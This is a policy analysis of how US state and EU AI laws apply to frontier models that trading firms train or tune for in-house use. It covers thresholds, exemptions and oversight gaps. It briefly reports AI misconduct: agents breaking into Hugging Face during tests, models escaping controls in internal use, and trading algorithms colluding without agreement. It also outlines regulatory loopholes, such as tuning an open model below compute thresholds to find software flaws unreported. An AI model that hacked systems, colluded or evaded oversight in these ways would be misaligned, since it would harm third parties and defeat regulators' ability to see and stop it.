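Suppose a trading firm trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it only in-house. Jane Street could do about that much computation in 90 days with a quarter of the chips it expects to have. No financial regulator would have to approve the run, so the remaining checks are laws written for AI developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

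| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU general-purpose model rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | About 10²³ FLOP for basic duties; more than 10²⁵ for the strictest |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million for the main duties | More than $500 million for the main duties | None |
| Kind of model | Trained on broad data, with general output and many possible tasks | Much the same | Significant generality and a wide range of distinct tasks |
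| In-house use | Covered | Covered | Covered above 10²⁵ FLOP, on the best reading |
| If the model predicts prices | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| If the model is general | Covered | Covered from January 2027 | Probably covered, if the firm uses it in the EU |

The price model easily exceeds the compute and revenue thresholds, but no law in the table covers it because it can do only one kind of task. The European Commission's guidelines exempt models that only play chess or forecast the weather, however much compute they use, and a price model is similar. The exemption is sensible for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. But California's law would do little about financial harm even if it covered the model, because it doesn't count a fall in share value as lost property.

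If the firm instead trains its model on text and code, California's law applies. The firm must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model in internal use escapes its controls. It must send the state's emergency office regular summaries of its assessments, usually every three months, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. It doesn't have to publish the report that developers issue on release, because it never releases the model. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, about what Jane Street took in every 13 minutes in 2025, averaged over the whole year.

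New York copied much of this and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, which would have the same results if it defines a frontier model the same way. A London firm that does no business in these states could argue that none of them can regulate it.

The answer is harder to work out in Europe, where the strictest duties fall on whoever places a model on the market, and a firm that keeps its model private seems not to. But recital 97 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, treats a developer that puts its own model into its own working system as having placed it on the market. The recital exempts purely internal uses that don't affect customers or people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always remain covered. The firm's model would presumably count as one of these, at 20 times the 10²⁵ threshold. Recitals aren't binding, so the firm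 could contest this in court, though it couldn't use the national-security exclusion that protects a defence ministry. If it lost, the Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is more than $1 billion for a firm of Jane Street's size.

XTX's data centres are going up in Finland, so a general model running there would be a plausible first case.

Firms have several ways to stay outside these laws, though moving the work to a subsidiary wouldn't help Jane Street, because California counts the revenue of affiliated companies. A hedge fund manager can more easily stay below the revenue threshold, because the fund's gains belong to its investors. A manager that charges 2 per cent a year on $20 billion earns $400 million before any share of the profits. That is below the threshold unless the fund itself counts as an affiliate.

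Tuning an open model is the most likely route for a trading firm, and also the easiest way to avoid the rules. Under California's law, a firm becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes responsible for it only if the changes take more than about a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3 that would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which XTX's chips could perform in about a day and a half, but ordinary tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. A fund could therefore train an open model to find software flaws without having to report it to anyone.

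The federal government's voluntary testing would miss the in-house model too, because it happens only before a release.

### Dangers that no financial supervisor looks for

Here is how the three tests of oversight apply to a financial firm's AI.

| System | See it | Stop it | Punish misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's lending or trading model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank's general model | Yes, mainly how the bank uses it | Yes, if the use is unsafe or unlawful | Yes |
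| Trading firm's price model | Rarely; regulators see its orders | Only its trading | Yes, for illegal trades |
| Trading firm's general model | Through reports to California and, from 2027, New York | Only in the EU, if the rules apply | Small fines in the US, large ones in the EU |

Banks do well on all three tests, but their supervisors look mainly for harm to the bank, its customers and the financial system. On hacking, they ask whether a bank could survive an attack by someone with a model like Mythos. They are not reported to be asking whether the bank's own model could attack a hospital or a power company.

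The gap matters more at trading firms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, and a trading firm testing a similar model would face the same danger, probably with fewer safety staff than OpenAI. If the firm had trained a general model above the threshold, California would expect a report afterwards. If it had instead tuned an open model, the victim might be the first outsider to find out.

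Market regulators could catch some misuse by looking at who profits from it. In 2015 the SEC charged 32 people and companies over a scheme in which hackers stole unpublished company announcements and traders used them to make more than $100 million. Investigators could follow the trades, but the scheme had run for about five years before the charges, and an AI agent that stole information for a fund could do a lot of damage in much less time.

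No financial regulator counts chips. A bank examiner may notice a large contract for computing power, but a private trading firm can sign one without telling a regulator, and Jane Street's became public mainly through its suppliers and the press. Regulators would also struggle to detect algorithms that keep their trades small without any agreement, as in the collusion experiments, because each order looks legal by itself.

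New York may narrow the gap. The RAISE Act puts its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers in the state, so from January 2027 one financial regulator will receive reports on frontier models and their catastrophic risks. Jane Street has its headquarters in Manhattan, so the office could be the first to deal with a trading firm that had trained a general-purpose model. It would still have no authority over a model that predicts prices or a fine-tuned open model.
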